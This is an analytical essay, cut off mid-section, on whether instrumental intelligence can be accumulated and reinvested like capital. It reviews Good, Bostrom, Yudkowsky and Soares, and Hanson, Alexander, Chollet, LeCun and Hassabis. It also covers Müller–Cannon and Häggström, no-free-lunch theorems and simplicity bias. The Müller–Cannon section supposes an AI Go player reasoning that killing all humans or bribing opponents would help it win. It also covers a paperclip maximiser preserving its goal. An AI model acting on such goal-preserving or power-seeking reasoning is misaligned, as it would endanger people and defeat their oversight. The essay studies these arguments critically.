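# Is instrumental intelligence a general resource that can be accumulated and reinvested?

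## What the claim says and where it came from

Instrumental intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, whatever the ends are. Several influential arguments about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) assume that this skill is roughly like capital in economics, a stock that a system can build up, move from one job to another and use to make more of the same. This assumption is mostly implicit, although much of the reasoning depends on it.

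Suppose engineers train a system to forecast river floods. It uses rainfall, snowmelt and upstream gauge readings to estimate the probabilities of different water levels at a town over the next five days. It does this well, and a nearby hospital asks to use it to plan nursing shifts. The computers would carry over, and some of the forecasting might, since admissions and rivers both have seasons and sudden surges. But knowing how long a flood crest takes to travel down one valley wouldn't help the hospital. The hospital also needs more than a forecast, because it has to choose who works when, within limits on hours, leave and qualifications. So whether the system's intelligence can move to the hospital depends on which part of the system we mean and what we count as moving.

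### Good, Bostrom, and Yudkowsky and Soares

The idea that machine intelligence might be used to create more machine intelligence is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing thought in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", according to the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which also lists a 1959 statement of the idea by the statistician I. J. Good. Later writers quote the version in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones.

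*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints Good's three-sentence argument as the starting point for a study of growth rates. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concludes that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

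Good's definition assumes breadth. His machine beats everyone at everything, including machine design, so he never has to show that skill at other things would bring skill at design. He also leaves open how much better each generation would be than the one before. If each improvement were half the size of the previous one, the machines would keep improving forever, but their total improvement would approach a limit.

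Much of the later discussion uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of intelligence. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defines it as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He wanted a definition that did not judge which goals are sensible, and he illustrates it with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan impeccably. This separation of intelligence from goals supports Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a much wider public. The Oxford Martin School (2014) described it as a study of what follows if machine brains surpass general human intelligence.

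A more recent statement is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president. They define intelligence as "the work of predicting the world, and the work of steering the world" (quoted in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*). Their online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, compares intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster in a wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but both count as engines because they turn another form of energy into motion. Likewise, anything that predicts and steers counts as intelligent, however it works inside.

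On this account, prediction has an objective score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what then happened. Because the score is a logarithm, the score for a joint forecast ("the river floods and admissions surge") equals the score for the flood plus the score for the surge given the flood. The total is therefore the same whether the forecast is counted as one question or two. Steering has no such fixed standard because it depends on the goal, and two equally skilled generals can be fighting for opposite outcomes.

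Predictive skills can share a common score without being a single ability that comes in larger and smaller amounts. Metres per second can measure both swimmers and cyclists, but that doesn't mean swimming practice prepares someone to win bicycle races. The supplement's own examples are narrow. The stock market forecasts short-term share prices better than almost any individual does, and the chess program Stockfish steers chess games better than any human, but neither could do the other's task.

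A "general" resource could be one that serves many ends or one that is useful for many tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares note in a footnote that one can teach a person to drive regardless of where that person wants to go. This shows that a skill can serve many ends, but not that it is useful for many tasks, since driving lessons don't teach anyone to fly. Similarly, a mayor who wants to evacuate houses and a speculator who wants to buy them cheaply could both use the flood forecast, but it covers only one river. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns neutrality between ends. The comparison with capital also requires breadth across tasks, and Bostrom himself allows that even a superintelligent agent might lack full instrumental rationality in some domains.

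### What makes something capital

A capital good is something people have produced in order to produce other things. The draft of the 2025 System of National Accounts, the United Nations standard for measuring economies, defines fixed assets as produced assets that producers use repeatedly or continuously for more than a year. It distinguishes them by this repeated use rather than by physical durability. The glossary entry *Fixed assets*, from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, includes intellectual property products alongside equipment and structures, so the asset doesn't have to be a solid object. It is therefore reasonable in principle to treat software, or what a trained system has learned, as capital.

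Building capital goods also means giving up present output. They last, but they wear out or go out of date. Some can switch between uses, as a lorry can carry bricks one week and apples the next, while others, such as a railway tunnel, can't. Some help to make further capital, as a machine tool cuts the parts of other machine tools.

Skills fit this description too. Becker (1994), in *Investment in Human Capital*, a chapter first written in 1962, analyses training as an investment with costs now and returns later, and divides it by where the returns appear. General training is useful in many firms besides the one that provides it. For example, an army machinist can work in a steel mill, and a doctor who interned at one hospital can practise at another. Specific training raises productivity more in the firm that provides it than elsewhere. Becker's examples include the training of astronauts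 and missile crews, and what a new employee learns about how a particular company works. Most training is a mixture and can be treated as a general component plus a specific one.

The distinction affects whether workers stay. The US armed forces paid for a lot of general training, and the people who had learned the most civilian-type skills were the least likely to re-enlist. According to Becker, well over 90 per cent of the country's commercial airline pilots had got much of their training in the military. Specific skills discourage workers from leaving because the investment loses its value when they do, and Becker calls this kind of capital very illiquid.

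However, Becker's idea fits AI imperfectly in two ways. First, by "general" he means useful to many employers. A doctor's training is general in his sense because many hospitals want doctors, even though it would not make her a machinist. The claim about instrumental intelligence requires generality across tasks, which is much more demanding. A flood forecaster that worked on every river would be general in Becker's sense but not in this one. Second, Becker can use wages to measure what training is worth at each firm. AI researchers have no common measure for comparing a better flood warning with a better staffing plan, so a statement such as "half of the skill carried over" needs to specify what "half" refers to.

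### Four properties

If instrumental intelligence is to behave like general capital, it needs four properties, each matching something that capital does.

*Generality* means that one capacity improves performance on many unlike tasks. *Accumulation* means that a system keeps its gains and adds to them, instead of losing them when it learns something new. *Redeployment* means moving a capacity built on one task to another task with much less work than building it again. *Reinvestment* means using a capacity to produce more of the same capacity. These four properties are separable, though people often treat them as the same thing, perhaps because human beings have all four to some degree. The flood system is a simple example of how a system can have one without the others.

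Generality does not imply redeployment, accumulation or reinvestment. Engineers might train one large model from the start on rivers, hospitals and electricity demand, and find that a shared core improves its work on all three. If adding a fourth task means retraining the whole model from scratch, the core is general but cannot be redeployed. If they then freeze the model and use it only for its three original tasks, they do not accumulate or reinvest anything either.

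A system with no breadth can still accumulate intelligence. A flood forecaster could learn from every storm season for thirty years, retain all of it, and model its river better than any living engineer, yet be of no use to a hospital.

A capacity can be redeployed without being very general if the old and new tasks are alike. River levels and daily admissions are both series of numbers with yearly cycles and occasional spikes, so a few days of retraining might turn the flood model into a decent admissions model. The same approach could fail on the staffing plan, which requires choosing as well as forecasting. And if retraining overwrites what the model learned about rivers, the capacity has moved to admissions and is no longer available for flood forecasting.

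Reinvestment may be the least intuitive part of the claim to separate from the rest. The flood system could help improve itself by identifying where new gauges would improve its forecasts most. It would then be using forecasting skill to gain more forecasting skill, though that skill has no use outside the valley. Reinvestment also need not lead to growth. If the riverbed shifts so much each winter that a fifth of what the system has learned becomes outdated, and the new gauges restore only that fifth, the system reinvests every year without improving overall. How much extra capacity a given amount of reinvestment yields (the returns) is therefore a separate question from whether reinvestment happens.

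### Three carriers

"The system" in the example includes the computers, the method and the trained skill, and each can hold capacity in its own way. The method is the design of the model and the procedure for training it. In a neural network, the trained skill consists of the weights, which are the numbers set by training. Yudkowsky's 2013 report already lists computing power, faster computers and better cognitive algorithms as separate objects of investment. Trained skill belongs on that list too, because it is distinct from the algorithm that produced it.

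The carriers behave differently as capital. Computing power is very easy to redeploy, since the same chips can run a flood model on Monday and a staffing model on Tuesday. But chips can't give their full capacity to both at once, and they wear out. A method doesn't wear out, and any number of people can use it at the same time. Becker similarly notes that without patents or secrecy, a firm's innovations become available to everybody, whereas nobody can use a worker's skill without the worker's permission. Trained skill in an AI system falls somewhere between a method and a worker's skill. Whoever holds the weights can copy them for almost nothing, which is not true of a doctor's training. But copying a flood model increases the supply without making the model fit new tasks or conditions, and one new dam upstream could make every copy out of date at once.

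Arguments go wrong when evidence about one carrier is used as evidence about another. Suppose the engineers use the same procedure to train a new model from scratch on the hospital's records, and it predicts admissions very well. The training method has generalised, but nobody has tested whether the flood system's trained skill does, so it would be wrong to report that the flood system "generalised to health care". Similarly, a chip that runs every kind of program shows that computing power is general, but not whether anything learned in one program would help in another.

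### Which conclusions rest on the claim

Good's conclusion, fast self-improvement, depends mainly on reinvestment, though gains must also accumulate and returns must not shrink too quickly. A system that was superb at AI research and mediocre at everything else could still start the process. Generality becomes necessary at the next step, where the process is supposed to produce a machine that is also formidable at politics, engineering and strategy. Reinvestment also takes more than one step. A system's research skill would have to produce a better method or better chips, and these would have to produce a more skilled successor, so weakness at any step would slow the whole process.

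The other conclusion is that agents with very different goals would all seek more intelligence. This is part of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. Better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, so an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi and an agent that wants to make paperclips both have a reason to improve their reasoning. Bostrom supports the related point about information with a standard formal result. The value of a piece of information is the expected result of deciding well with it, minus the expected result of deciding well without it. In the idealised model this value is never negative, and it is zero when the information would not change any decision, as when a river gauge reading could not alter any of the hospital planner's shifts.

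Bostrom lists several exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for intelligence of its own. Acquiring and storing knowledge takes resources, so an agent may reasonably decide against it. One of his examples is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. He puts a very high value on cognitive enhancement only when an agent has fairly unbounded goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

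Even where the exceptions don't apply, the thesis has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, each agent wants to be better at whatever its own goals require. This seems hard to deny, and it could be true even if each skill were useful for only one task, just as every firm wants well-trained staff but not the same training. On the strong reading, there is a common stock of intelligence that all these agents would want, and an agent that built it up for one purpose would be equipped for the others. Only the strong reading requires intelligence to be general and reusable across tasks. If only the weak reading holds, the paperclip maker and the calculator of pi would both try to improve themselves, but either might have little use for what the other had learned.

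## Does "intelligence" name one capacity?

The strong reading requires a common stock of intelligence that both the paperclip maker and the system calculating pi could draw on. Some critics reply that no such stock exists. They argue that "intelligence" is a loose summary of many separate abilities, and that talk of building it up wrongly treats it as a single thing.

### Hanson on betterness

In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson imagines someone who discovers a basic theory of betterness and uses it to improve his health, wealth and work ethic, and then the theory itself. After several rounds he can build a successful business, get elected or raise an army, and he can soon take over the world if he wants to. Hanson thinks the story sounds silly because we have little reason to expect a useful general theory of "betterness", a word that mostly describes what people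 want.

Hanson argues that people who worry about an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" to mean little more than mental betterness. An intelligent person, company or nation has "a great many useful capabilities", rather than a particular capability called intelligence. Making something broadly smarter therefore means improving many different capabilities, which generally can't be done quickly. He allows one exception. If a drug has left someone hardly able to think, stopping it will improve a great many abilities at once, but only because that removes an obstacle. Hanson doesn't rule out a powerful general theory of intelligence, but he wants clearer signs that one exists before taking the worry seriously.

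Hanson had made a similar argument about cities in *Is The City-ularity Near?* (2010). By his figures, the land in and around New York was worth about 5.5 trillion dollars in 2002, mainly because of how the city is organised. Nobody understands in any depth why that organisation works so well, yet nobody fears that a genius will find the deep theory of cities, build a vastly better city on empty land and use the profits to conquer everyone else. Cities work because people have got lots of details right. Hanson thinks minds are similar, with so many interdependent parts that gradual improvement works better than redesign.

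One commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, called the comparison a straw man. The commenter argued that nothing could improve cups of tea, cars and girlfriends all at once, but that a mechanism supporting all kinds of intelligent behaviour is conceivable. This limited point seems right. Unlike a cup of tea and a car, which have no parts in common, the abilities of one mind all run on the same brain or chips, so a change to the shared parts could affect them all. The commenter quotes Hanson as answering that theories of betterness can exist but "are unlikely to add great power". That is a more modest claim than saying the concept is empty, and it makes the disagreement about how much power such theories could add.

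Another commenter pointed out that improvement might not require a theory. Someone with a brain-like program could add neurons, check whether the program ran mazes better, and keep the change if it did. Hanson's argument is mainly about improvement through methods that somebody understands well enough to write down. It has less force against trial and error, which can improve things that nobody understands.

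### Alexander on strength

Scott Alexander gave a fuller answer in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He was responding to a Twitter post rather than to Hanson, but he accepts much of what Hanson says about the word "intelligence". Alexander considers concepts in general to be "bundles of useful correlations".

His main example is strength. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" is shorthand for many separate claims, such as that Tyson would win at boxing, wrestling and lifting weights, and that he has the better grip. The shorthand works because these abilities tend to go together. If arm strength were unrelated to grip strength, and neither helped anyone win a fight, people could fairly drop the word "strength". Even as things are, Tyson might box better than Arnold Schwarzenegger but lift less, and then there may be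 no answer to which of them is stronger. Similarly, Einstein was clearly more intelligent than a toddler, but we may not be able to say whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

The abilities in a bundle go together for ordinary physical reasons. Arm and leg strength, for example, go together because the muscles are similar tissue in the same body, ageing weakens them all, and testosterone builds them all up. Alexander gives comparable reasons why mental abilities go together, including schooling, nutrition, lead exposure and, across species, the number of neurons. He also notes that verbal and mathematical test scores correlate about as closely as the grip strengths of a person's two hands.

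To show that a bundle can feed its own growth, he imagines a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Only a strong person can open it, and that person can then take the steroids and become stronger. This is reinvestment, and it doesn't require an essence of strength.

The example also shows that reinvesting strength once doesn't guarantee further growth. There is only one box, so the process stops after one step. For strength to keep growing, there would have to be more boxes that the added strength could open, and the steroids in each would have to be worth the effort.

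Alexander offers two real cases of people becoming smart enough to make themselves smarter: iodine supplements and writing. Iodine supplements raised average IQ by a few points by correcting a deficiency. This looks much like Hanson's drug example, because it removes an obstacle and can't be repeated once everyone has enough iodine. Writing is a better counterexample to Hanson, because it gave people something they had never had and let each generation add to what the last one wrote down.

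A bundle of correlated abilities may not work like a stock of capital. Across a population, people with strong arms tend to have strong legs, but someone who exercises only their arms won't get much stronger legs. A correlation between abilities suggests that they share some causes, but it doesn't show that a gain in one carries over to another. Steroids would strengthen both arms and legs, whereas arm exercises would mainly strengthen the arms. So it matters a great deal whether an improvement in AI is more like steroids or arm exercises.

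Alexander thinks AI developers have found something like steroids for intelligence. He says a bigger, better-designed neural network trained on more data does better on a very wide range of tasks, which is why GPT-4 outclassed GPT-2. This is his version of what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson, that methods which scale with computing power beat methods built on human expertise. If he is right, developers have the kind of general method for increasing intelligence that Hanson doubted in 2011, though it is a way to train models, not a theory of the mind.

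In *I Still Don't Get Foom*, Hanson argues that there is "no one place to improve" intelligence, so he can't see how one project could improve itself vastly faster than the rest of the world. A general way to improve intelligence would undermine this argument, but his conclusion might still hold, because a method that every company can use doesn't put any one company far ahead. Alexander claims only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, and says his essay doesn't show that one will happen.

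### Chollet on bodies and cultures

François Chollet, creator of the machine-learning library Keras, made a different argument against the idea in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always tied to a particular body, environment and culture. A human brain placed in the body of an octopus on the sea floor might not survive for long. Children who grow up without human company don't develop ordinary human abilities. Most of what lets people solve problems lies outside their heads, in language, books, tools and institutions. Chollet concluded that improving a brain alone could not cause an intelligence explosion, because its surroundings would soon limit what it could do.

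Much of this is plausible, but intelligence could still be a general capacity. A lorry engine needs fuel, roads and a driver, but it can pull many kinds of load. Surroundings also don't explain everything, since a chimpanzee raised in a human household has books and company but doesn't learn to read. Something about the human brain must make it better at using them. This ability could be very general across the situations people face, even if it would fail on the sea floor.

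Chollet's account of culture even supports part of the comparison with capital. If most human intelligence is in books, tools and institutions, then a large stock of it has accumulated over thousands of years, and people have used it to produce more. Alexander's example of writing fits this pattern. But Chollet gives us reason to doubt that a single machine could hold the whole stock and enlarge it on its own. A machine trained on a library would absorb some of the stock, but it might still need factories, laboratories and other people to add to it. How much this dependence would slow the process is a question about returns, which the octopus example doesn't help to answer.

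### LeCun and Hassabis on generality

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, went further than Chollet in December 2025. On *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, he said that there is no such thing as general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and feels general only because people can't perceive what they are unable to think about. He made the same point in a talk at Columbia University, which Columbia Engineering reported. His favourite example is chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they lack the speed and memory to search through many lines of play.

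Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, which is the practical implication of mathematical results called no-free-lunch theorems. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, abstract computers that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, and so could in theory learn anything computable. He also found it remarkable that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

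Hassabis's first argument, the appeal to Turing machines, ignores how much time, memory and data it takes to move to a new task, and redeployment depends entirely on that. A cheap home computer with unlimited memory could also run any program, given long enough, but nobody would conclude that it was intelligent. His second argument, about jet aircraft, is more relevant because aircraft design is a long way from anything that shaped the human brain. Even so, thousands of people designed the 747 with the help of a long engineering tradition, so it is partly evidence about the cultural stock that Chollet described.

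LeCun's chess example has a different weakness. It shows that people are bad at one task compared with machines, but not that their range is narrow. Someone can be mediocre at a thousand different tasks because a single capacity helps with all of them. The claim about instrumental intelligence requires only that kind of breadth, not perfection or the ability to learn every possible task. LeCun himself describes intelligence as predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan, which is close to Bostrom's definition. He therefore seems to accept a single description of intelligence while denying that any creature has it without limits.

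Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors developed the position in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They reply to Hassabis that people have neither universal nor general intelligence. Even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they don't think is obvious, people can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their memory, time and attention are limited. They propose replacing the goal of artificial general intelligence with what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system would have this if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast the system acquires new skills. They say this is closest to Chollet's 2019 definition, except that they object to calling it general.

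They give several arguments for specialisation. The more tasks a system spreads its finite energy over, the less it has for each. Training on several tasks at once can worsen performance when the tasks compete for space in the network, an effect called negative transfer. Some large models already send each input to a specialised subset of their parameters. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, made its great advance by concentrating on that one problem. They expect that a system that had to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry would lose to a specialist at each task, unless it contained something like two specialists.

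The energy argument works only if effort spent on one task doesn't help with the others. If the tasks have a common core, work on that core helps with all of them, so the energy doesn't have to be divided in the same way. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that joint training can help when tasks share an underlying structure. The dispute is about how much structure useful tasks share, so the energy argument can't settle it.

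A more basic difficulty is that fast adaptation would itself be a redeployable capacity. Suppose one of these systems learned in turn to forecast floods, plan nursing shifts and fold proteins, each far faster than a system starting from nothing. Whatever made it fast would have helped it learn all three tasks. The three finished specialists might be of no use to one another, but the capacity that produced them would be general in the sense that the comparison with capital requires. The paper comes close to saying so when it states that specialising in a wide range of tasks requires the ability to learn "generic knowledge", which places the generality in the ability to acquire skills rather than in the finished skills.

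One of several remaining disagreements is about where the system's speed comes from. It might come from a good learning procedure, in which case the method generalises, or from generic knowledge the system already holds, in which case its trained skill generalises. Goldfeder and colleagues favour training on unlabelled data to acquire such knowledge, and they also favour internal models of how the world behaves, so they seem to expect some of both.

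Whether intelligence can accumulate is also an open question. If every specialist begins as a copy of the same adaptable system and nothing it learns returns to the original, the system can be redeployed but does not grow, and the thousandth task will take as long to learn as the first. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, made a similar distinction in another round of the dispute. According to The Decoder, he said that the reasoning of current models keeps getting more general but that they still cannot learn from experience.

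Finally, Hanson's question about intelligence also applies to adaptability, which may not be a single capacity either. A system might learn to solve new forecasting problems in minutes but need months for new planning problems. A single figure for its speed would then be an average over whichever tasks the testers chose. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise rival definitions because testing them would take an ever-growing list of tasks, but their own measure also needs a list, and they leave open how to decide which tasks are useful enough to include.

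### Müller and Cannon on two senses of "intelligence"

The arguments so far concern whether intelligence is one capacity or many. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) instead make a logical objection, that the standard argument for existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction) uses "intelligence" in two senses. In brief, their version of the argument has two premises.

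- Premise 1: People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
- Premise 2: An agent could have any goals, however intelligent it is.
- Conclusion: Building such an AI would therefore put humanity's existence at risk.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises if "intelligence" can mean something different in each. In Premise 1, it means human-like general intelligence, but much more of it. In Premise 2, which is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence. But if the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

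Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If both concern general intelligence, the second premise becomes doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them on ethical grounds, so an agent far better than people at virtually everything should be able to do so too. If both concern instrumental intelligence, the first premise becomes doubtful. AlphaGo plays Go at a superhuman level but threatens nobody, because its calculations cover only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about things outside the game, such as its electricity supply or its opponents' weaknesses. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

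Müller and Cannon sharpen the dilemma with an imaginary system called AlphaGo+++. According to the risk argument, this system could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it apparently couldn't work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find this line arbitrary, and ask why a system that can think widely enough to be dangerous wouldn't also think about whether its goals are worth having. They consider rescuing the argument by assuming either that no goal is better than any other, or that the system could see what is right without being moved by it. They think both assumptions need a defence that nobody has given.

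The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) defends the risk argument in a reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He contends that both premises need only instrumental intelligence, and says he can't think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. He also distinguishes two senses of "accessible". A thought is weakly accessible to a system if the system can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the system can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could certainly consider whether killing everyone has negative utility. But if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the statement is false, and high intelligence would help the system reject it.

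Häggström also explains why a system might reflect on its final goal and keep it. The system would have to use its current goal as the standard for comparing goals. A paperclip maximiser considering a switch to protecting ecosystems would judge the switch by how many paperclips it led to, and so would usually keep its goal. He allows for odd exceptions. If a more powerful AI threatened to destroy the maximiser and all the paperclips it could find, but promised to make 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximiser changed its goal, then changing would produce more paperclips.

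He concedes that all this could fail if three contested philosophical claims are all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent who knows them will act on them. He also admits that part of his defence is slightly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligent system can have a stable final goal. He is sceptical of the three claims but doesn't rule them out, and concludes that they reduce the risk but don't remove it.

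Häggström's reply mostly succeeds against the charge of invalidity. Müller and Cannon's "general intelligence" combines breadth across tasks with a readiness to revise one's final goals, but an agent can have one without the other, as their own example suggests. The general who gives up a battle has a far broader view than the foot soldier, but she is still trying to win the war, so she has changed her means and kept her end. An agent could therefore have broad enough abilities for the first premise and still have almost any goal, as the second requires, unless all three of the philosophical claims hold. Häggström's remark that all intelligence is instrumental is less convincing, since almost any ability will count as serving a goal if we describe the goal suitably, but his reply doesn't really need it.

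However, the reply doesn't answer the question about AlphaGo. Müller and Cannon asked how a system that is excellent at one task becomes good at others. Häggström starts with a superintelligent system, which by definition is already better than people in virtually every domain, so breadth is part of the definition, as it was in Good's argument. To bribe an opponent, AlphaGo+++ would have to know what money is and how people respond to it, and no amount of practice at Go would teach it that. The idea of an agent with broad instrumental intelligence is consistent, but this doesn't tell us whether skill at one task grows into skill at others.

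### Coherence and size

Conceptual argument can settle some of these objections. A claim about the growth of intelligence can be true even if "intelligence" summarises many abilities, so the word's looseness doesn't make an intelligence explosion incoherent. But an argument is invalid if a term changes meaning between premises, and the most tempting change here is from "useful for any goal" to "useful for any task".

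Conceptual analysis can't establish how large any of the effects are. Suppose that building a hospital planner from nothing takes 1,000 hours of work, and that starting from the flood system takes 950. The two tasks have something in common, but the hospital saves only 5% of the work. If starting from the flood system takes 10 hours, the comparison with capital becomes very useful. The same concepts apply in both cases, so the hospital would have to measure the hours to find out which case it is in.

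## What mathematics says about general prediction and planning

The hospital has to measure how much work it saves, but mathematics can rule out some answers in advance. Some theorems concern whether one predictor could work for every task, and others concern what an agent must have learned if it can reach many different goals. Critics of general intelligence most often cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which were the basis for Hassabis's concession that every finite system must specialise.

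### No free lunch

David Wolpert published a no-free-lunch theorem for learning from examples in 1996. A year later he and William Macready published one for search, the problem of finding the best of many options by trying them one at a time. Roughly, all algorithms do equally well on average over all possible problems.

A small example shows why. Suppose a town's river has three kinds of dangerous day: heavy rain alone, fast snowmelt alone, and both together. On each kind of day the river either always floods or never does, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules. A learner sees what happens on the first two kinds of day and must predict what happens on the third. The table compares two learners. The sensible one predicts a flood if it has already seen one, and the contrary one always makes the opposite prediction.

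| Rule | Rain | Snowmelt | Both | Sensible learner | Contrary learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flood | flood | flood | right | wrong |
| 2 | flood | flood | no flood | wrong | right |
| 3 | flood | no flood | flood | right | wrong |
| 4 | flood | no flood | no flood | wrong | right |
| 5 | no flood | flood | flood | right | wrong |
| 6 | no flood | flood | no flood | wrong | right |
| 7 | no flood | no flood | flood | wrong | right |
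| 8 | no flood | no flood | no flood | right | wrong |

Each learner is right about the third day under four of the eight rules. Any other learner would do equally well, because exactly two rules fit whatever happened on the two days it saw, and those two disagree about the third. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a version in which someone predicts on three successive mornings whether breakfast will be tasty. There are 128 possible methods of predicting. Each is right on all three days in one of the eight possible histories, on two days in three histories, on one day in three histories, and on no days in one.

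Researchers often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, in which they hold back some of the data, test each method on it and keep the one that does best. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) shows that, averaged over all possible problems, keeping the method that does worst on the held-back data would work just as well.

The average counts every rule equally, so none of this shows that general prediction is impossible in our world. Choosing among the eight rules at random is the same as tossing a separate coin for each kind of day, so we could learn nothing from the river's behaviour in rain about its behaviour in rain and snowmelt together. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. In a real river, adding snowmelt to rain doesn't take water away, so we can discard the three rules under which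 the river floods in rain alone or snowmelt alone but not in both together. If the other five are equally likely, the sensible learner is right four times in five and the contrary learner once in five.

Wolpert treats the equal weighting as a mathematical tool and doesn't claim that it describes the world. His underlying result is that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the frequencies of different problems. But he adds that knowing some problems are more common than others isn't enough to justify a method, because some unequal weightings favour the contrary learner. Anyone who recommends a method still has to say which weighting holds and why the method suits it.

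*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, discusses exactly when all search methods do equally well on a finite set of problems. This happens if and only if the problems are equally likely and the set contains every problem you can make by shuffling the outputs among the inputs. For example, a river's level rises and falls over several days, so shuffling the days would produce a river that jumps between drought and flood overnight. No collection of real rivers includes all those shufflings. Igel and Toussaint think the kinds of problems people care about in practice are unlikely to meet the condition.

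### One method for many kinds of data

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems are simpler than most possible problems. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them in a loop. Most strings of digits have no such short program, and at most one in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. The no-free-lunch average is therefore taken almost entirely over incompressible data, on which no learner of limited size can do much better than guess.

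Real data turned out to be very different. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks to label images and rows of tables, then used the networks to compress the labels. For most of the datasets, the compressed labels and the network together took up far less space than a plain list of the labels.

They also took tables on subjects such as airline delays and turned each row into a small picture, with one pixel for each column. They gave these pictures to convolutional networks, which are designed to recognise images and rely on neighbouring pixels being related. The neighbouring pixels in these pictures were unrelated, but the networks still predicted well, and a general preference for simple patterns accounted for almost all of their success. Language models have the same preference. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence of numbers fell exponentially with the length of the shortest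 formula for that sequence. Even untrained GPT-2 networks, with random weights, produced simple sequences more often than chance would.

This is good evidence that a method can be general, but much weaker evidence that trained skill can be, because the networks learned each table from its own data. Two tasks can both be simple even if learning one doesn't help with the other. For example, a railway timetable and a cookery book both compress well, but knowing one doesn't help anyone write the other.

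Kolmogorov complexity can express this difference exactly. K(y) is the length of the shortest program that produces y, and K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that does so when given x. If x is the flood data and y is the hospital's data, the gap between K(y) and K(y|x) is how much shorter the program for the hospital's data can be when it has the flood data. This gap can be almost zero even when K(x) and K(y) are both small. Nobody can compute the gap exactly, so researchers have to estimate transfer between tasks by experiment.

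Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain differently why some learning methods work on so many problems. They argue that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a set of assumptions that the user supplies. An engineer might assume that the river's level depends on the last five days of rain, and a hospital manager might assume that admissions depend on the day of the week. The method is generic because it makes good use of whichever assumptions it receives. On this account, some of the apparent generality comes from the people who choose the assumptions, and they have to choose again for every new task.

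Goldblum and colleagues think much of this choosing could be automated. They calculate that if someone tested 100 million candidate models on 20,000 held-back examples and kept the best one, there would be a better than 99% chance that its true error was within 3.4 percentage points of its measured error. The winner's score would therefore be unlikely to owe much to luck. But at least one candidate still has to suit the task, and they accept that testing so many would be impractical.

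### Solomonoff's universal predictor

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that applies the preference for simplicity to every computer program that might be producing the data. A program L bits long starts with weight 2<sup>−L</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. As data comes in, the predictor discards every program whose output doesn't match, then predicts the continuation with the most total weight among the remaining programs.

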